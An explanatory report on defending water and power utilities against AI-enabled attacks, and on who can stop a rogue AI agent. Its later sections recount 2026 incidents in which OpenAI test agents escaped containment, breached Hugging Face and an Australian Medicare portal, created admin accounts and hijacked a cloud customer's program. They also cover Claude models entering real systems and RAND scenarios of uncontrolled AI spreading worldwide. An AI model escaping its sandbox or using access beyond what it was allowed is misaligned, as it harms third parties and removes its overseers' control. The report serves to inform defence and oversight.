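An offline backup is a copy of data, software and controller settings that no machine on the network can reach. An agent that breaks into the network can delete everything else, but not this copy. Keeping one requires storage, and staff time to make fresh copies and practise restoring them. In a 2024 survey of ransomware victims by the security company Sophos, 94 percent said the attackers had also tried to compromise their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. Physically disconnecting the backup prevents this, but the copy can still fail if it is out of date or if staff made it after the intruder had changed the settings.

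Manual operation keeps the service going while the computers are unusable. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also disabled equipment for controlling substations remotely, so staff had to operate some substations by hand for months.

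Manual operation requires paid staff and regular practice. A utility that has automated its sites and reduced its staff may not have enough people to visit them all, and operators who have never run a plant by hand may not manage it in an emergency. Some work is also too fast for people, such as keeping a power grid's frequency steady, which needs adjustments within seconds. In July 2026, Braham had one failed pump and water in a storage tank, which put it in a much easier position than the operator of a national grid would be.

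### AI tools, from advice to automatic repair

An owner can benefit from AI without letting it control anything in the plant. Tools differ in how much they do before a person has to act.

| What the AI does | What people do | Example | Is it non-agentic defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about one setting or piece of code | Check the answer and make the change | An engineer asks a model to look for mistakes in a firewall's rules | Yes |
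| Searches a whole program and lists its flaws | Confirm the flaws, write the patches and install them | Anthropic's scans of open-source software | Not for whoever runs the search, but yes for an owner who only installs the patches |
| Finds flaws, then writes and tests patches | Approve and install the patches | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | The same |
| Finds flaws, writes patches and installs them on running systems | Set limits and review the results | An automatic repair system in a plant's network | No |

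A model that searches a whole program for flaws is an agent, because it chooses where to look and which tools to run. But it can work on a copy of the code at the supplier's office, where a mistake can't open a valve. A mistake there may produce a bad patch, but the supplier and the utility can both test the patch. An owner may therefore use only non-agentic defences in its own plant and still depend on suppliers that use agents.

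DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested the third kind of tool. An earlier DARPA contest had used simplified programs, but this one, which ended in 2025, used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies depend on. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that each team's system had to find flaws and write patches with no human help and within a limited budget for computing and AI models. Experts had planted realistic flaws in the software. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), one competing team's account, the systems could use the internet during a round only to reach approved AI models and the resources needed to build their software.

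In the final, the teams together found 54 planted flaws, at least three-quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), an analysis of the competition data, found a persistent gap between what the individual techniques could do and how reliably whole systems worked. No system had to install a patch on a working power station or hospital network, so the contest provides good evidence for the third kind of tool but little for the fourth.

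### What Project Glasswing has fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners at launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and offered access to more than 40 other organisations. None of the 11 was a power or water utility. Utilities were to benefit mainly because their suppliers would find flaws before attackers did.

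The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that organisations had so far released more than 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 flaws. The ratio is only a rough guide, since one patch can fix several flaws. The 33 survey reports behind the figures also classified their findings in different ways, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

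Progress on open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count of reported and patched flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that by 22 May the company had reported 1,596 flaws to software maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

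Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings by November and confirmed 94 percent. But Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, pointed out that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings but had marked only 217 as fixed in its detailed ledger. That comparison is too harsh, because most findings had not yet reached a maintainer and the ledger omits many of the 629 fixes in Anthropic's own total. VulnCheck's evidence about the quality of the findings is more troubling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being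 vulnerabilities and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

Anthropic's model also rated severity too high. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5 percent of them critical or high severity, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check its claims.

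The main obstacle appears to be the human work of fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Many of them are volunteers. Companies that fixed their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

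OpenAI also gives selected defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions on security work, through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's October scan of Linux showed the same imbalance between finding flaws and fixing them. The company said it was reporting the flaws and submitting patches, starting with the most critical. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 similar flaws in the kernel, and people were publicly discussing roughly 300 more.

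On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Infrastructure operators may apply for the first, which covers tasks such as investigating incidents and analysing malware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Only a few organisations, which the US government helps review, may use the models to test power grids and similar systems. A small waterworks writes almost no software of its own, so it will probably gain more from its suppliers' patches than from access to a model.

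Those patches also have to fit old equipment. IBM and Red Hat run a service called Lightwell that rewrites fixes to work with the older versions of open-source software that companies still use, so they don't have to upgrade first. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in October that Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws. IBM and Red Hat did not name the affected software or rate the flaws, and organisations outside the service have to wait for a public fix. A similar service for industrial controllers would help many utilities if the manufacturers cooperated.

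### How fast attackers exploit flaws

The main objection to defence without autonomous AI is that people are too slow. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in the trade magazine POWER that AI can discover and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an incident. He gave no source for either figure, and his company sells security services, but other evidence supports the general point.

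Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that in 2018 and 2019 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch appeared. By 2023 the average was five days. For 2025, Mandiant estimated that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch. These averages include only flaws that attackers used. Most flaws are never known to be exploited, and VulnCheck had seen attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credited to Anthropic.

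Patching takes longer. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of exploited flaws in firewalls and remote-access equipment during the year, and took a median of 32 days. Industrial plants may take even longer, because installing a patch can mean stopping the equipment, and a patch that disrupts a controller could do more damage than an intruder. A nuclear reactor, for example, usually shuts down for refuelling only every 18 to 24 months. American grid standards give utilities 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan some other way to reduce the risk.

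An autonomous system could install patches sooner, but unless it could also write them, it would not help with flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. A utility usually has neither the source code for its controllers nor the right to change it. Patches would also still have to wait for testing and shutdowns.

A simple rule can sometimes provide protection. In October, Linux developers fixed a flaw that could let a remote attacker take over some servers without logging in. According to Hackaday, the fix was four lines long, but the widely used Ubuntu and Red Hat versions of Linux were still vulnerable at the end of the month. Somebody was already scanning the internet for servers to attack. Owners could protect themselves by switching off the feature that exposed the flaw and restarting the affected programs. They could also block a type of network message that almost no legitimate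 traffic uses. Neither step needed AI or a patch, but someone had to read the warning and act on it.

### The UK tests of AI attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far AI agents can get through simulated networks. Taking over the first, a company network, requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The model at first failed on the second network, which simulates an industrial control system. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported that the institute had seen the model complete both networks.

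The simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute said it therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The results show that an agent can connect many steps into one attack if nobody interferes. That is still alarming for a small utility, which may have nobody monitoring its network at night.

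The tests also don't show how much the measures described above would slow such an agent. Researchers could test this by running the same attack several times, adding stricter permissions, a one-way link or a human security team, and comparing how far the agent got each time.

### Autonomous defence or bounded autonomy

In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) argue that fixed rules and human-centred procedures don't suit attackers whose AI plans and adapts. They want defensive agents that monitor a network continuously, remember earlier incidents and change their response as an attack develops. For example, an agent might connect a failed login today with someone exploring the network months ago, then decide whether to disconnect a machine at once or watch the intruder longer to learn its aims. Li and Zhu support this mainly with game theory and case studies of security testing,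 repair and deception.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues for limiting AI autonomy in infrastructure because AI systems learn from past data, which does not represent the surprises that become the worst crises. An automated mistake in one network can also spread to others that depend on it. The paper would allow full automation for routine tasks and for those where people are too slow, such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds. It also argues that a person should be able to override AI in steady operation, approve its actions before it restores service after a failure, and set its goals and limits in a crisis.

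The two sides are closer than their language suggests, since Li and Zhu also want an agent to refer ambiguous or high-impact decisions to people. They disagree mostly about who handles ordinary intrusions, and neither paper compares the two approaches in a working utility. American, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies have taken the more cautious view. Their May 2026 guidance advises organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, with close monitoring and human oversight, according to Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

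Human approval can fail too. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure, describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a grid company that retrieves advice from a manual an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator under pressure accepts it. The review therefore calls for limits on what the system can do as well as human approval of its actions. It describes "bounded deployment", in which the AI has restricted permissions and connections and staff can undo its changes.

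A defensive agent also needs considerable power to be useful. If it can disconnect any machine in a plant, an attacker who deceives or takes over the agent can do the same. An owner would have to weigh the attacks the agent might stop against those it might make possible.

### Which tasks need speed

An owner can take most protective measures months before an attack, so these measures don't have to keep pace with the attacker. A one-way link blocks incoming commands however many an agent sends. Verified software and offline backups also work without anyone responding. These measures take time and money beforehand, and an autonomous defender would add little to them.

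A utility that detects an intruder still has to remove it from its network. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and an AI agent might be faster. Even a good engineer can't respond that quickly if she is asleep when the alarm goes off. Hiring people to watch the network at all hours would help, but many small utilities can't afford it on their own.

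However, the only step in ejecting an intruder that has to be very fast is containing the attack, by cutting the connections through which it could spread. Finding every password the intruder stole and every program it left behind can then take days without much further damage.

A fixed rule can contain an attack within a fraction of a second. A utility could set its plant to disconnect from all other networks whenever someone tries to reprogram a controller outside agreed maintenance hours. This rule requires no AI, but it can't distinguish an attacker from an engineer working late, and an attacker who knew about it could trigger it repeatedly.

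How much this matters depends on how well the utility can work while disconnected. A waterworks with full storage tanks and staff who can run the pumps by hand may lose little from an unnecessary shutdown of its connections, so it can use strict rules and wait until morning to investigate. A grid operator constantly exchanges data with power stations, and disconnecting because of a false alarm could itself cause a blackout. The case for autonomous defence is therefore strongest for systems that need both fast containment and continuous connections.

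A grid company could restrict a defensive AI agent to its office network. Hugging Face used AI in its own defence in July 2026, but a software company can usually restore a machine that it disconnected by mistake. A grid company could accept the risk of such mistakes on office computers and let the agent block accounts or isolate laptops, while a one-way link kept the agent away from the grid's controls.

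## Who can stop an AI agent that acts outside its limits

An AI agent may send its commands through several computers, but the model that chooses those commands has to run on physical machines. Whoever controls those machines can stop the agent by switching them off. Everyone else can only cut the agent off from a particular victim, account or network. The times below are rough estimates and assume that each party already knows where the agent is and what it is doing.

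| | What it can do | Authority it needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Stop the model on machines it controls | None | Minutes to hours |
| **Cloud provider** | Suspend a customer's account or machines | Its contract with the customer | Minutes to hours |
| **Victim** | Remove the agent from its own network | None | Hours to days |
| **Network operator** | Block traffic to and from known addresses | Its contracts and telecommunications law | Hours |
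| **State** | Order others to act, or seize or disable machines itself | A warrant, court order or emergency power | Days to months |

### An agent on its developer's machines

An agent is simplest to stop when its model runs on machines the developer controls. The developer needs no warrant and can end the run with a few commands. American officials have no specific power to order the developer to do this. Federal officials would have to ask the developer, go to court or use a general emergency power. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

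But the developer has to notice the problem first. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* reports that four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing too much data for employees to watch every system in real time.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to reveal their full ability. The models, running as agents, were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out and looked for the test's answers. They guessed that the answers might be held by Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model trained to be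 highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal server, and OpenAI discovered they had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, blocked the routes they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

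The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the systems that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the earliest from 9 July (technical timeline, quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee said the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

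Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ejected the agents itself. Its AI tool for sorting security alerts connected several suspicious signals. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The company found no tampering with the public models on its site. It also improved its alarms so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

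At that point Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used or who was running it. OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later another alert led OpenAI to unexpected activity by agents in its research systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singled out this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. OpenAI announced its role on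 21 July.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within three days, but this protected only its own systems. The agents' model was still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July, nine days after the intrusion began, agents there gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using the family of research models involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version, which was receiving little traffic. So even a developer working on its own machines needed more than a week to find every version of the model in use.

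Hugging Face told the FBI about the break-in before OpenAI made the connection, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. CTech reports that Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and that the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. Nothing public suggests that any agency identified the agents or helped to stop them. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing credentials.

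If OpenAI had searched its own records for connections to Hugging Face on 17 July, it might have found its agents' activity before the next alert. An agency that had received both Hugging Face's report and a report of the June alert would also have had some reason to suspect OpenAI, though it might have needed more detail to be sure.

Outside researchers have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert and OpenAI's discovery of its own role, so the account of the company's response relies mainly on its own report and on Reuters' unnamed sources.

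### When AI models refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face had to work out which of the agents' many actions had done real damage. It first sent records of the attack to leading AI models that run on their developers' servers. The models refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

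Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai that anyone can download and run. By its own estimate, the company finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Because it ran the model on its own computers, it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised other companies to have a capable model tested and ready before they need one.

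That advice is harder for a small utility to follow, since it may not have the hardware to run a large model or anyone who knows how to use one. Approval to use a less restricted hosted model would help if the utility, or the firm it calls in an emergency, had obtained it beforehand. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access only after the attack. The utility would also have to decide whether it could safely send records of its plant to an AI company.

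### Incidents that came to light months later

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. Some of the other victims in 2026 noticed nothing until the developer told them.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, after the portal refused it access to some information. The agent read non-public files, including aggregate health statistics, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI discovered the break-in when it reviewed past tests after the Hugging Face incident, and had recorded it by 12 August.

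Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released to parliament, reports that on 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and started checking it after the weekend. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

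OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had delayed notifying victims because it wanted to understand the facts, but now thought it better to notify them with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

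Australia's step-in powers could not have stopped the agent, because nobody knew about the incident while it was happening. The government set up a task force afterwards. It is also considering whether OpenAI committed a crime and whether to refer the case to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation.

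After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, which the models had mistaken for part of a simulation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic started the review and suspended all its cyber tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the organisations on 27 July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

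Outsiders have found some cases before the developer acknowledged them. Months after the Hugging Face break-in, an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* notes that researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a break-in in May.

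| Incident | Who noticed | Who stopped the agent | Wait before the developer told the victim or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face, July** | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI on the rest | 9 days |
| **Hugging Face accounts, May** | OpenAI and later an independent researcher | No known intervention at the time | 15 weeks until OpenAI published part of it |
| **Medicare portal, June** | OpenAI, in a later review | No known intervention at the time | 83 days |
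| **Anthropic's tests, from April** | Anthropic, in a later review, for at least two of the three victims | Anthropic suspended its tests after the intrusions | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The longest part of the delay usually came before the developer started looking for incidents. Once Anthropic began its review, it identified the incidents within about a day and notified the victims three days later. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after recording the Medicare breach. It has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and is searching about 50 petabytes of test data for more.

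These searches can find only incidents that left a trace in the developer's records, so they will miss an agent that acted outside the recorded environment. The known cases may therefore be easier to detect than the rest. In all of them, the model was still running on systems its developer controlled, so they don't show whether anyone could stop an agent that its developer could no longer switch off. They also show little about attacks on essential services, because Hugging Face and the Medicare statistics portal hold data and don't run equipment that could injure someone if an agent changed its settings.

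### An agent on rented or stolen computers

An agent can use somebody else's computer in two ways that call for different responses. It may only send commands through the computer while its model runs on the developer's systems, or the model may run on that computer.

In July, OpenAI's agents took over a program that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), but Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents used the accounts of four users on four outside services in all. OpenAI (2026) said that they used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

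If Modal had spotted the activity, it could have suspended the customer's program under its contract, probably within minutes. This would have closed one of the agents' routes to Hugging Face, but they might have found another. Only OpenAI could stop all the agents, because their models ran on its machines.

An agent could run on rented or stolen computers only if it or someone else first copied its model there. Nobody has reported this in the incidents of 2026. If it happened, the developer could cancel passwords and describe the agent's behaviour to investigators, but could not switch the agent off. The cloud provider would become the most important defender. As John Thickstun of Cornell pointed out, few places can host the most capable models, which narrows the search. A smaller model would be easier to hide among ordinary customers' workloads.

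A provider can close an account quickly if it knows which one. A utility under attack may see only an internet address, which the provider has to match to a customer. American law lets the provider give the government information about that customer without a warrant if the provider believes in good faith that somebody could die or be seriously injured. An agent tampering with chlorine levels would probably meet this test, but one copying billing records would not, so investigators would normally need a court order in that case.

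The customer's name may also be false. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. Even correct records might lead to an innocent customer whose account the agent had stolen. That customer could help by changing the stolen password and saying which activity was their own.

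Network operators can block traffic to an agent when the provider is slow or uncooperative. Lumen, for example, blocked traffic to the KV botnet's new servers in December 2023. But an operator has to find the new address each time an attacker moves. Several customers may also share one address, so blocking it can cut off a clinic or a school along with the agent.

The state has the most legal authority to stop an agent but will often be the slowest to act. A judge can approve a warrant within hours in an emergency, but investigators still need evidence that the right machine is at the address, and they may have to test their commands first, as the FBI did with the KV Botnet routers. If the provider is willing to suspend the account, officials may do better to tell the provider what they know and seek a warrant only for the evidence.

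### Copies in several countries

If copies of an agent are running in several countries, closing accounts one at a time may not be enough. Defenders do not have to remove every copy at once, but they do have to remove copies faster than the agent replaces them. Suppose each copy starts another every two days on average (the numbers here are invented, since nobody has measured the real rates). If defenders take five days to find and remove a copy, each copy leaves an average of 2.5 successors and the total grows. If they take one day, each copy leaves an average of half a successor and the agent eventually dies out.

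They could also slow down the copying. Cloud providers, for example, could watch for new customers who suddenly rent a lot of the specialised hardware that large models need. Good security at ordinary companies helps too, because it leaves fewer machines for the agent to take over.

No single party has authority over all the copies of a rogue agent. A cloud company can close accounts in its own data centres worldwide, which might remove many copies within hours, but it cannot control a rival's machines. An American warrant does not bind a company in Brazil that has no connection with the United States. Investigators can ask the Brazilian authorities for help, but formal requests are slow. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign governments' requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that China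 and Russia have not joined, requires each member to have a contact point available 24 hours a day. These contact points are most useful for preserving evidence quickly while a slower request goes ahead.

Police in different countries can work together when they have time to prepare. In January 2021, after about two years of investigation, authorities in eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. A new version appeared that November. Investigators might not have two years to stop an agent that can copy itself, but governments could use the same kind of operation if they had agreed beforehand who would contact each provider and what evidence the provider would need.

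Each victim would still remove the agent from its own network. If the agent is running on its developer's machines, victims may need protection only until somebody reaches the developer. If copies are spread across several countries, victims may have to keep the agent out for months.

### The US government's capacity

The US government has created several bodies for AI, but none has a public mandate to find and stop a rogue agent. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy, and its recommendations are due about 1 February 2027. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, wants to settle incident reporting and how companies and agencies should respond when something goes wrong.

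Clayton holds developers responsible for what their agents do. According to MeriTalk, he said that when officials learned that Anthropic's agents had filed visa applications on the State Department's website, they immediately told the company to help those affected, fix their systems and prevent it from happening again. Instructing the developer can work quickly if it cooperates and still controls the agent. But even a willing developer may be unable to stop a copied model that it no longer controls.

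The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's concerns as foreign governments, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to the attorney general, lead it. Its announced purpose is to keep people from misusing or compromising American AI, so an agent that nobody directed falls outside its main concern. Prosecutors could still consider whether the agent's developer had broken the law.

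The NSA opened an AI security centre in 2023 to advise companies on protecting their AI systems, drawing on what the agency learns from foreign intelligence. It is one of the two centres where developers can now voluntarily report incidents, so it may be among the first to see that two companies are describing the same agent. Its public role is to analyse and advise. The NSA as a whole and US Cyber Command have far greater technical abilities, but there is no public plan for using those abilities against an agent with no government or criminal group behind it.

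Under the 2016 directive on major cyber incidents, the FBI would probably lead the pursuit while CISA helped the victims. Officials practised part of this in June 2024, when CISA held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies talked through a response. Such an exercise can reveal that participants lack the right contact details, but it does not test whether a cloud provider could find and close a hundred accounts in an afternoon.

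### RAND's exercise with a simulated security council

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise about a more serious crisis. Participants acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to advise the president during a worldwide cyberattack. In the second part, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and damaging economies and armed forces, with no known motive.

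Participants favoured very different responses depending on whether they thought the attacker was China, terrorists or a rogue agent, and some of these responses could not be combined. For example, a government that believed China was responsible might threaten retaliation, while one facing a rogue agent would want China's help in finding copies of the agent on Chinese territory. Participants therefore put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly.

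Many also thought that existing capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue agent had spread as far as the scenario described. Their priorities were faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

The exercise consisted of discussions among invited participants, who did not try to find or disable an agent, and its designers had decided in advance how far the agents had spread. It is therefore better evidence of what officials would need to know than of their chances of success. Its emphasis on identifying the attacker fits what happened at Hugging Face, where even the developer took nine days to work out that its own agents were responsible.

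### Last resorts against a worldwide rogue AI

Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), looked at what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and threatened large numbers of people or the survival of the government. It considered three options: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system.

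An electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even that might not work, because buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding alone can reduce its strength tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The pulse could also cripple electricity grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

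Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Vermeer thought it physically impossible to disconnect it all in time. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic or look up website names might be more feasible, but a capable AI could probably find ways around the damage. People would suffer more than the AI, since payments, hospitals and some industrial controls depend on the internet. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

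The AI tools would spread between computers, either using up computing power that the rogue AI needed or deleting the rogue AI wherever they found it. Vermeer considered them more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. A tool under tight human control might be too weak, while a more independent one might go rogue itself. The tools would have an advantage because they could openly use whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

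He concluded that current technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that prevention and planning with other countries mattered more. His study was a preliminary review of published evidence, with no new experiments. It left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because they could not work worldwide, but he thought they would probably be better wherever officials knew which machines to target. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents came close to his scenario, and local measures would have been enough to stop all of them.

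The two drastic options would also harm the infrastructure the state is trying to protect. A water utility might survive the rogue AI's attack and then lose electricity because its own government used an electromagnetic pulse. During an internet shutdown, the utility would need to be able to run its equipment by hand, an ability that also protects it from ordinary hackers. How well owners can work while disconnected therefore partly determines which emergency measures a government can use without doing too much harm.

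### China's emergency planning

China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, refers to AI security alongside cybersecurity and data security. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. A framework published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator includes preventing a loss of control over AI among its principles.

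The Chinese government also has more direct ways to act at home. Infrastructure operators must report serious cyber incidents within an hour, and the state owns the main telecommunications networks. With approval from the State Council, the central government's cabinet, officials may restrict communications in a region during a major security emergency. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. A government with this much control is technically able to shut down a region's communications, but doing so seriously harms everyone who lives there.

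American officials depend more on cooperation from private companies and on judges' approval. Their plans for AI are also newer and more scattered. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended adding AI to CISA's guides for responding to incidents, the practices for developers date from October 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force has yet to make its recommendations. The American approach makes it harder for the government to disconnect a region by mistake or for political reasons, but it may also delay the response if a company refuses to act.

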